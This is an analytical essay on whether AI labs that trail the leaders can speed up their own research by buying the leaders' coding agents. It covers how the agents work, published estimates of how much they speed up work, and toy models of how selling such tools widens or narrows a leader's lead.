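# Whether follower AI labs can automate their research with the leaders' commercial AI tools

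## Leading labs, follower labs and the tools one sells to the other

A few companies train the largest AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and a group of younger firms in China. People in the field call them labs, although most now depend on selling products. Since 2025 one of those products has been the coding agent, which is an AI model joined to software that lets it read and edit files, run programs and carry out tasks with many steps. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI launched a rival, Codex CLI, that April.

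Building an AI model consists largely of writing and running software, so a tool that writes software also helps to build the next model. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes researchers who are beginning to speed up their own work in this way. It compares this with the computer scientist I. J. Good's 1964 prediction that the first machine smarter than a human would bring on an "intelligence explosion". The lab with the strongest tools uses them in its own research and also sells them, sometimes to labs that are trying to catch up with it. A narrower and more immediate question than Good's is whether those labs can get the same speed-up by buying the tools.

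### What a coding agent does

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how far its staff rely on its Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. These jobs are the programs that train and test models on a cluster of linked machines. An engineer set Claude to work on the incident with little more than some text and access to the cluster.

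From that point the work runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's product, and Anthropic's agent works in much the same way. The harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder and of what the agent may touch, and finally the engineer's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on the developer's servers. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the failed jobs. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop stops when the model returns an answer without requesting a tool.

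Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the product's documentation, divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and debugging the crash involved all three. Claude looked through the running jobs. It then tested environment settings, which change how a program behaves without changing its code, one at a time, and each test took at least one pass through the loop. After narrowing the cause to one obscure debugging flag, it reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Diagnosing a slow run would call for the same procedure, with the run timed before and after each change.

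The job took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally have needed two to three days. Anthropic chose to publish this case, so it is better evidence of what the tool can do than of what it usually does. The same account reports more broadly that 76% of Claude Code sessions at Anthropic succeeded on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a second Claude model graded the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly finished the task without needing correction.

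On long tasks, the harness has to manage a growing prompt, because each request repeats the conversation so far and a model can take in only so much text at once. When the conversation nears that limit, Codex and Claude Code replace the older part with a shorter version, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. Two agents that use the same model can therefore perform differently on a week-long problem if their harnesses handle this differently.

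When a lab buys its agent from a competitor, the harness usually runs on the lab's machine and the model on the seller's. Every request therefore sends the seller whatever code, logs or results the agent has looked at. According to Bolin, OpenAI has agreed not to keep some customers' data, but the data still has to reach its servers. The seller can also cut off the lab's access to the model. The harness, however, is not tied to one model. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, and a user can point it at any server that follows the same request format, including one that runs another developer's model.

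### Which parts of building a model an agent can take on

Debugging a cluster is one of many tasks in AI research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is an attempt by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, to list the rest, modelled on the catalogue of occupations that American labour economists use. It lists more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building the code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The crash falls under the fourth phase, in a group called "monitoring runs". Each task also gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves.

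*Research acceleration* (2026) sorts OpenAI researchers' use of agents by the same list. In January 2026, most of that use was for research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output. As use of agents grew during 2026, fewer researchers came to the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for experiments that had gone wrong, and one team has stopped holding them. Even so, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

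Anthropic applied Epoch AI's ratings to its own research and development in September 2026. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude worked at level 4 on 26% of it in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at level 3 or above on more than 90%. Claude did not reach level 5 in any area the company measured. Both companies sell the tools they are grading, and Epoch AI calls its own scale quite subjective. Still, the two accounts agree on where the agents are strong and where they are weak, and it is not obvious what either company would gain by inventing the same weakness.

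That weakness is in deciding what to do next. Anthropic tested it by taking 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asking its models for the next step. Another model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice in 64% of cases. On 127 other moments, when the human's choice had already been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

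A coding agent used to plan, run and analyse experiments, including experiments on AI models, is usually called a research agent. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of these agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. OpenAI calls its own system a "research intern", and its definition has a similar limit. It covers well-defined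 research tasks set by a person, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### Four ways to buy one

The simplest purchase is a subscription. A person or company pays a regular fee for the finished agent, including its harness, and uses it through a terminal, a desktop program or a code editor extension. Anthropic sells Claude Code through several individual and team plans. A researcher can sign up without their employer arranging anything.

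A lab that wants to build the model into its own systems will more likely use the API, the paid connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model that its developer runs. The customer pays by the amount of text processed. It can write its own harness or use the seller's. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents a package that embeds the loop of Claude Code in a customer's own programs. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of model time a day at API prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, the median figure comes to more than $150,000 a year per researcher. OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, but a follower that wanted to work in the same way with a rival's model would have to pay something close to them.

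Cloud resellers are a third route. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and each also offers models from other developers. A lab that already rents its servers from Amazon can call Claude from the same account and pay for it on the same bill.

The last route is through a third-party code editor such as Cursor or Windsurf, a program for writing software that has an agent built in. The editor's maker buys access to models from several labs and resells it under its own subscription, usually with a menu for switching between models. This route depends on the labs being willing to supply the editor as well as its users. Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025 after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company.

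Sellers can identify a lab more easily through some of these routes than others. A lab with a large API account is a named customer with a visible pattern of use, but its engineers are harder to pick out when they use personal subscriptions or go through a code editor company's account.

### Leader and follower

A leader here is a lab whose AI tools are the strongest on sale or in internal use at a given time. A follower is a lab that trains its own large models but has weaker tools. A company that only uses AI is neither.

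Whether a lab is a leader or a follower depends on the product and the date. In 2025 OpenAI had the best-known chatbot in the world and was about to release GPT-5, and by most measures it was not a follower. But The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* put Claude Code in the lead among coding tools, and OpenAI's staff were using it. Christopher Nulty, a spokesperson for Anthropic, said this was "no surprise". According to *WIRED* reporting that The Decoder summarises, OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was comparing Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related material. Anthropic ended OpenAI's access that August.

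The two companies describe the episode differently. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) gives OpenAI's account, which is that it used the access for benchmarking and safety work that is standard in the industry. Nulty was speaking for a supplier in a dispute, and he did not say how many OpenAI engineers used Claude Code or what they used it for. His statement is good evidence that a leading lab preferred a competitor's coding tool for at least some work, but weak evidence that the tool improved GPT-5.

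A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. It linked a record number of experiments per researcher to the adoption of Codex, its own product, but noted that its computing power had also grown. A lab can evidently stop being a follower in coding tools within about a year, at least if it starts with OpenAI's money and staff.

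### Five claims

Whether follower labs can keep pace by buying the leaders' tools depends on five separate claims, and people who disagree about the answer often disagree about only one of them.

- Uplift: the tools speed up AI research. Research uplift is the number of times faster a lab's research goes with AI tools than it would without them.
- Parity: the version on sale is close to the one that the leader uses itself.
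- Access: followers can get the tools and keep them, whatever the contract terms and the seller's second thoughts.
- Conversion: followers can turn the tools into better models, which also takes computing power, data and people who know what to try.
- Fallback: something nearly as good remains for a follower that has lost access.

Keeping pace here means holding the distance to the leader steady. A follower can do that with purchased tools only if parity, access and conversion all hold, at least roughly. Uplift determines how much the tools matter. If they hardly speed up research, neither lab gains much from them, and the distance between the two depends on other things. If the uplift is large, a follower without good tools falls behind quickly. The leader also has more reason to keep its best version to itself, on the view (called lead amplification) that a lab slightly ahead in automating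 research will pull further ahead.

Fallback matters only if access fails, so a follower with a secure supply needs it only as insurance. After a cutoff, fallback replaces both parity and access, and what matters is how far the substitute falls short of what the leader is using at the time. The substitute might be another lab's agent, the follower's own, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Conversion is necessary in every case, since a lab short of computing power stays short of it whichever agent it uses.

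Each of the five is a matter of degree, and how much a shortfall in one matters can depend on another. Parity is the clearest example. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If a tool makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose that agents can do half of a lab's research work, and that the leader's private version does that half ten times faster while the version on sale does it only five times faster. The leader's research then goes 1.82 times as fast as before and the follower's 1.67 times, so a tool twice as fast gives the leader an advantage of about 9%. If agents do 95% of the work, the same two tools give speed-ups of 6.9 and 4.2, and the leader is about 66% faster. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the weaker tool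 covers as much of the work as the stronger one, which favors the follower. But they illustrate how a gap between the private and public versions that leaves a follower slightly slower than the leader while people do half the work could leave it much slower once agents do nearly all of it.

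## What selling the tool does to a leader's lead

If lead amplification is right, the first lab to automate much of its research will pull away from the others. On the opposite view, a leader that sells its tools gives its rivals the same speedup, so the tools cannot widen its lead. Both views assume that the tools speed up research considerably, but they differ over who benefits.

### The first lab pulls away

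I. J. Good's prediction was about a machine and left out competition between companies. Competition had entered the discussion by November 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began exchanging blog posts that later became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagined a business plan for a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help to improve one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson doubted that much would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse, had tried something similar in the 1960s, building computer tools meant to help his team build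 better ones. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but thought this was because the feedback was weak. Engelbart's tools made his engineers a little faster, which was not enough to produce the next improvement much sooner. Yudkowsky argued that a small lead can decide a race when the feedback is strong. He imagined several states running simulated human researchers at ten thousand times human speed, so that fifty minutes amounts to about a year of work. If one state finds a way to make its researchers think 50% faster, and finds it fifty minutes before the others, it gains an extra half-year of thought, in which its researchers may find another couple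 of improvements of the same size. Yudkowsky did not expect this particular future, but used it to show that races become less stable as each competitor does more of its own research and production internally.

Applied to AI labs, the argument needs four premises:

- Premise 1: AI tools speed up AI research, including the research that produces better tools.
- Premise 2: A better tool speeds it up more than a worse one.
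- Premise 3: Each lab works mainly with tools that it has built itself.
- Premise 4: Rivals cannot make up the difference in other ways, such as copying published ideas, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its models.

If all four hold, lead amplification follows.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), of the research group Forethought, argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that the leader could extend its lead under certain conditions. Once AI systems do all the work of improving AI software, progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the resulting gains, since each round of gains supplies the effort for a faster round. They think this is about 50% likely for software alone, and that a frontrunner with the most chips and the best algorithms could then "pull very far ahead" if the explosion is large enough. If progress also depends on designing better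 chips, they expect power to be spread more widely, because chipmakers would hold some of it.

A companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives a probability of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These figures are guesses about a lab that has automated all of its research, which no lab has done. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the two men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a much faster jump, within weeks or hours. Davidson and colleagues consider such a jump very unlikely, partly because training a new model now takes about three months.

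FutureSearch, a company that publishes forecasts, applied the argument to investment in 2026. It concluded that people who back new labs such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab do not believe in recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. That conclusion depends on the third premise, because an investor who believes in recursive self-improvement could still back a new lab if they expect it to rent the leaders' agents.

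### Rivals buy the same speed

Hanson's 2008 objection was also to the third premise. In one post he listed conditions that affect the winner's margin in a contest. The margin is larger when earlier wins help a firm win again, and smaller when information leaks or firms need inputs from one another. He expected AI developers to have customers, follow common standards and share most of the content that made their systems useful, so he found it hard to see how one project could get vastly ahead.

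Yudkowsky argued that improvements would not spread easily between AI systems. Two programs with different designs store what they have learned in forms that the other cannot use, so an improvement to one does not carry over to the other. Even if trading improvements were technically possible, a group that published its own would have to trust every partner not to hold back something better.

The market for coding agents doesn't closely match what either Yudkowsky or Hanson described. A follower that rents a finished model avoids Yudkowsky's first obstacle, because it needs only the model's answers and doesn't have to merge the leader's model with its own. But the follower also gets less than Hanson had in mind, because it receives the model's work without the training methods behind it. The dependence is also mostly one-sided, since the leader seldom needs anything comparable from the follower.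 Yudkowsky's worry about partners who hold something back still applies, since the leader may keep a better version of the model for itself.

*Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, a short forum post, applies the argument directly to selling models. Whitfill was replying to people who expect recursive self-improvement to secure the position of today's leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has made that case about America's lead over China. In Whitfill's example, OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead, at far lower cost because it never had to develop the earlier models. Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown that OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

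Set out in the same way, the argument runs:

- Premise 1: AI tools speed up AI research. (Lead amplification starts from this premise too.)
- Premise 2: The leader sells the tool that it uses itself, or something close to it, soon after building it.
- Premise 3: Followers can buy that tool and use it to build rival models.
- Premise 4: The tool speeds up a follower's research about as much as the leader's.

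These premises imply that a better tool speeds up both labs together and does not extend the leader's lead. Whitfill's stronger conclusion, that the follower takes the lead, does not follow. OpenAI would have GPT-8 at least as early as the follower, so it could start on GPT-9 first. Using GPT-8 as a researcher also would not give the follower a way to train a model at that level, though it might help the follower find one sooner. Whitfill's point about cost holds up better. A follower can skip the expense of developing the research tools, and a lab that spends less to stay close may be hard to outpace. Whitfill also expected the leading labs to use their best agents internally, which is a reason to doubt the second premise.

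*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a fictional leader called OpenBrain whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's internal model, Agent-1, speeds up its algorithmic progress by 50%, making it faster than its competitors'. In the scenario, China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% if it stole the model. On these assumptions, the benefit goes to whoever can use the model, so a rival that rented it without restrictions should gain something similar.

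### A lead with and without purchased tools

A small model shows how much depends on the purchase. Every number in it is illustrative. One month of progress means what either lab achieved in a month before it had AI tools. The leader starts six months of progress ahead and has an uplift of 3, so in a year it makes 36 months of progress. The follower's progress is twelve times its own uplift, and the gap at the end of the year is

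gap = 6 + 12 × (leader's uplift − follower's uplift).

| Follower's tool | Follower's uplift | Follower's progress in a year | Gap after a year | Time the leader needs to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1.5 | 18 months | 24 months | 8 calendar months |
| A slightly older version of the leader's | 2.5 | 30 months | 12 months | 4 calendar months |
| The same as the leader's | 3 | 36 months | 6 months | 2 calendar months |

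Access to the slightly older tool adds twelve months of progress to this follower's year, two-thirds as much as it would make by itself. The leader's lead still doubles, from six months of progress to twelve. In calendar time, however, the lead shrinks from six months to four, because the leader was at the follower's present position only four months earlier. An observer could therefore correctly report either that the lead has grown or that it has shrunk, depending on the measure.

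In the model, a follower needs an uplift of 2 to keep the leader's lead from growing in calendar time. At that speed, the follower makes 24 months of progress and finishes 18 months of progress behind. The leader covers that distance in six calendar months, so its lead in time is the same as at the start. Below 2, the follower falls further behind in both progress and time. Between 2 and 3, it falls further behind in progress but narrows the gap in time.

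The gap in progress matters to a customer choosing between the two labs' current models, while the gap in time matters to a government that wants to know how long it has before a second lab can do what the first has just done. At high uplifts, a large gap in progress can be a small gap in time. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assigns an uplift of 25 to the stage at which AI surpasses human researchers, and 250 to the stage after that. At 25, a leader covers six months of progress in about a week, so a follower six months of progress behind with the same tool would be about a week behind in time. A follower still working at 1.5 would fall behind by almost two more years of progress every month. The forecasters attached a disclaimer to these estimates in December 2025, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out their newer model, so the old multipliers are best read as an example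 of how large the numbers in this debate can get.

### What the model leaves out

The uplifts in the table stay fixed for a year, but lead amplification depends on their rising as the tools improve. Let *L* and *F* be the leader's and follower's progress, and let *u*(*x*) be the uplift from a tool built at level *x*. The leader moves at d*L*/d*t* = *u*(*L*). A follower that builds its own tools moves at d*F*/d*t* = *u*(*F*), so the gap widens as long as better tools give more uplift. Yudkowsky described recursion in a similar form in 2008, with the rate of progress coming to depend on the progress already made. He conceded that such a process can be slower than an ordinary one if the returns are weak enough.

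A follower that rents the leader's current tool moves at *u*(*L*) instead, as fast as the leader, so the gap stays the same however steeply *u* rises. With a version that is *d* months of progress older, it moves at *u*(*L* − *d*) and falls slightly further behind each month. If each advance adds more uplift than the one before, the gap widens faster over time. The two arguments can therefore rest on the same assumptions about how powerful the tools are and still reach opposite conclusions, because they differ on whose level of progress sets the follower's speed.

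Delay matters more when uplift is rising. Suppose the leader's uplift is 2 for the first half of the year and 4 for the second, which again gives 36 months of progress. The follower's own tools give an uplift of 1.5, and it uses them until it can buy the leader's. If it gets each version three months late, it makes 28.5 months of progress and the gap grows to 13.5 months. If it gets each version six months late, it makes 21 months of progress and the gap grows to 21 months, which is not much smaller than the 24 it would have reached without buying anything.

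Limits on use have a similar effect. A follower that can run the older tool (2.5) for only half of its work time, and its own (1.5) for the rest, averages 2 and ends the year 18 months of progress behind. If the leader instead sells the tool for six months and then stops, the gap at the end of the year is the same, but it then grows by a month and a half every month. This may also be optimistic for the follower, because a lab that has relied on a rival's agent has had less reason to improve its own, so its own tool might fall short of 1.5.

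A follower pays for the tool from the same budget as chips and salaries. At the median rate among OpenAI's researchers, more than $150,000 each per year, a follower with 500 researchers would pay more than $75 million a year. A well-funded lab can afford that, but a small one might have to choose between paying for agents and paying for the computing power to test their ideas. The same agent also helps a lab less when it has fewer chips for experiments.

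*AI 2027* suggests another correction. Its multiplier applies only to improved algorithms, which the AI Futures Project estimates account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from using more computing power, which the multiplier does not speed up. If the multiplier applies to only half of progress, a leader with a multiplier of 3 moves at twice the old pace overall, and followers with multipliers of 1.5 and 2.5 move at 1.25 and 1.75 times the old pace. After a year the gaps are 15 and 9 months instead of 24 and 12. With the same tool the gap is still 6 months, and the leader covers it in three calendar months instead of two. The correction therefore shrinks both the leader's advantage and the benefit of buying the tool.

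### What the leader gets in return

In the model, a leader that refuses to sell to a follower is 24 months ahead after a year, and one that sells the slightly older version of its tool is 12 months ahead. To make up the difference, the leader's sales would have to speed up its research by a third, so that it made 48 months of progress in the year instead of 36.

The leader can get some of that speed by buying more chips. If research speeds up with the square root of computing power, again an assumption for the example, going a third faster takes about 78% more computing power. Fees from rival labs would cover only a small part of this. The $75 million above is small beside the billions that *AI 2027* has OpenBrain spend on recordings of people doing long tasks. But the leader sells the same agent to banks, software companies and individual programmers, and their fees could add up to enough.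 So the leader would do best to sell to everyone except competing labs, and the harder those labs are to keep out, the more of its lead it gives up to earn the revenue.

Serving customers brings in money for chips but also uses them up. An article quoted in the comments at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about technology and China, describes research and deployment competing for computing power inside the leading companies. *The Rise of Agent Labs* (2025), a blog post, relays an estimate by Epoch AI that running models took 28% of OpenAI's computing power, counting ChatGPT, the video generator Sora, Codex, the API and internal use. The figure is second-hand and from 2025, but it allows a rough bound. If OpenAI had stopped running models, even for its own staff, and moved all of that computing to research, its research computing would have grown by about 39%, and on the square-root rule its research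 would have gone about 18% faster. It would also have lost the income that pays for its next chips, and its researchers would have had no agents. On these figures, a leader gains little by giving up all its customers unless it expects the race to end before the lost income matters.

RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled a related trade-off in competition between blocs. The model tracks how advanced each bloc's AI is, how widely it is deployed, and how much hardware and capital the bloc has built up. In some scenarios the gap becomes effectively permanent because advanced AI directly speeds up further AI progress. In others, wide deployment is a major cause. This gives limited support to the idea that selling can itself widen a lead, because a bloc's customers are mostly its own firms, whereas a lab's customers include the labs it is racing.

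By selling its tool, the leader also learns how the tool fails. Hanson explains Engelbart's disappointment by arguing that tools improve through the small insights of many users. If he is right, a lab that keeps its agent to itself misses out on those insights. Engineers at a rival lab are especially useful customers because their work closely resembles the leader's own research. How much the leader learns depends on what data it may keep, and a rival will want it to keep as little as possible. There is no good measure of how many months of progress this feedback is worth.

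Much of the lead lost by selling also depends on what else is on the market. If the leader refuses to supply the follower, but another lab sells it an agent with an uplift of 2.3, the follower makes 27.6 months of progress instead of 30. Refusing gains the leader only 2.4 months of lead, and the fees go to a competitor. A leader far ahead of every other seller gains much more by refusing, nearly the full 12 months if the follower's only alternative is its own tool at 1.5. Labs with close competitors therefore have a reason to keep selling, while a lab far ahead of its competitors has a reason to stop.

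OpenBrain in *AI 2027* behaves in roughly this way. It keeps Agent-1 to itself until several competitors' public models match its previous one, and then releases it. A year later it has Agent-2, which can triple the pace of its algorithmic progress, while the latest Agent-1 could only double it. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2. Its stated reason is that the model is dangerous, but *AI 2027* puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision and adds that the company wants to focus on its own research. If rivals could buy the latest Agent-1 and get its full benefit, they would progress at twice the normal pace while OpenBrain progressed at three times that pace. In the simple model, a rival that started six months behind would still be six calendar months behind after a year, but the gap in progress would have tripled to 18 months, and OpenBrain would have collected fees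 throughout.

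## How much AI tools speed up AI research

The uplifts of 2.5 and 3 in the example of a leader and a follower are invented numbers. Published figures range from tasks that take 19% longer with AI to a program that runs 52 times faster after AI has rewritten it. They differ so much largely because they measure different things, and four of these are easy to confuse:

- Code share: the proportion of new code that AI writes.
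- Output per engineer: how much finished work each person delivers in a given time.
- Task speed: how much faster one particular job goes with AI.
- Research pace: how much faster the lab's research goes as a whole, which is its research uplift.

A workplace can score high on one of these and low on another. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) as AI-authored, but the paper's main estimate is that AI had raised each developer's output to only 1.46 times its earlier level. Such a gap can arise because engineers do more than type code. If typing code takes a fifth of their week, a tool that does it instantly saves them only that fifth, and they finish 1.25 times as much.

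### From one task to the whole job

The formula behind Amdahl's law comes from adding up time. If a piece of research took one unit of time without AI, the share *p* that a tool makes *s* times faster now takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 5, the new time is 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52, and the speed-up is about 1.9. A tool ten times as fast, with *s* = 50, would raise the speed-up only to 2.4, and it cannot exceed 2.5 while 40% of the work takes as long as before. If the original tool instead helped with 80% of the work, the speed-up would be 2.8. At this point a lab gains more from a tool that helps with more of its work than from one that does the same work faster.

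The formula holds only if people do the same mix of work as before, but in practice they do more of the work that AI speeds up. If the researchers in the example still spend 60% of their time on the work that AI makes five times faster, each week they do what would have taken three weeks without AI, plus the usual 0.4 weeks of other work. That adds up to 3.4 weeks' work. But they do no more of the other work than before, so if the research needs both kinds in the old proportions, it goes no faster.

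Some of this extra work is still useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. According to Anthropic, this kind of work would not have happened otherwise, so counting it as four years saved would exaggerate the speed-up.

### What the leading labs measure

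Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, up from low single digits before it released Claude Code. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Many of its staff thought in late 2025 that Claude's code was worse than human code but now consider the two about equal, though not all agree.

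The 52-fold figure comes from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The figure measures how much faster the finished code runs, not how much time Claude saved. It also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic advises against reading it as a real training speed-up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that software already running at 50% of its possible efficiency can at most double in speed. The code that uses most of a lab's computing power is probably closer to its limit than the code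 in a test.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The estimate covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which helps exclude work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

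Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research, partly because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The report supported this claim with an earlier staff survey. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thought the survey was weak evidence because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and badly framed questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests. For follower labs, METR's more important objection is that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully, since a lab can gain a great deal from a tool that could not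 replace an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic assesses the overall pace in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and in its Risk Report of August 2026. It found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. This is compatible with the poll, because the formula gives a speed-up below 2 if the fourfold gain is real but applies to less than two-thirds of the work that sets the pace. But the finding is compatible with anything from no acceleration to nearly a doubling. Anthropic is also judging itself, and a low figure is convenient for it in a document about risk.

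Anthropic's automation index put the share of research work that Claude leads at 26% in August 2026, but this figure may not be a good estimate of the missing *p*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges difficulties including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to grade AI-generated work. A larger problem for measuring uplift is that the index does not measure speed.

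To illustrate with invented speeds, suppose that the index describes how researchers used to divide their working time, and that the 26% of work Claude now leads goes ten times faster. Claude collaborates closely on roughly another 64%. If that work goes 1.5 times faster and the last 10% does not speed up, the work as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. If the collaborative work goes only 1.1 times faster, the whole goes 1.4 times faster. The overall speedup therefore depends mainly on how much time people save on work they still do with Claude, which the index does not measure.

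OpenAI's figures also need converting to show the pace of research. Experiments per researcher and agent-workdays are inputs to research, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort. OpenAI also reported in July 2026, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody claims that its research sped up by anything like as much. It may be more informative that OpenAI's researchers are posting fewer requests for help in one of the main channels where they turn to other teams. The company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the difference. Each question that an agent answers saves the time of both the person who would have asked and the person who would have replied.

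### Trials and field studies of bought tools

The most reliable way to measure a tool's effect is a randomized trial. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly lasting an hour or two, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time, which is a good reason to discount polls in which people estimate their own speed-up.

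METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast. New recruits took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers these estimates of the speedup unreliable and probably too low. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and AI probably helps these developers a lot. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and some of its records of working time were poor.

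Some developers gave up paid work rather than go without the tools, which is weak evidence that the tools have become valuable. But their refusals show what they prefer, not how much faster the tools make them, and developers in the first trial were wrong about their own speed.

He and colleagues could not assign AI at random, so they compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. They collected 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Their company sells customer-support software and gave its engineers Cursor and Claude Code without limits on seats or tokens. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

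The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise came from company-wide changes, and once the researchers removed whatever affected everyone in a given month, the gain was 1.46 times. Output rose about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the rest of the gain came as they used it more. A separate calculation put the gain at 1.99 times after nine months. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Comparing adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gives about 1.14 times, but this method probably understates a gain that grows with use.

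There is little sign that the public target led engineers to split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests as before, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as the company sent much of the reviewing to automated reviewers. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise, though He and colleagues warn that this measure would miss slower damage to the codebase.

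Anthropic has the same problem and calls human review its new bottleneck. It also appears, to a lesser degree, in public AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI-written code. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The review rate for those with traces was lower, by a median of 8 percentage points, but this gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, so a few very prolific people probably account for it.

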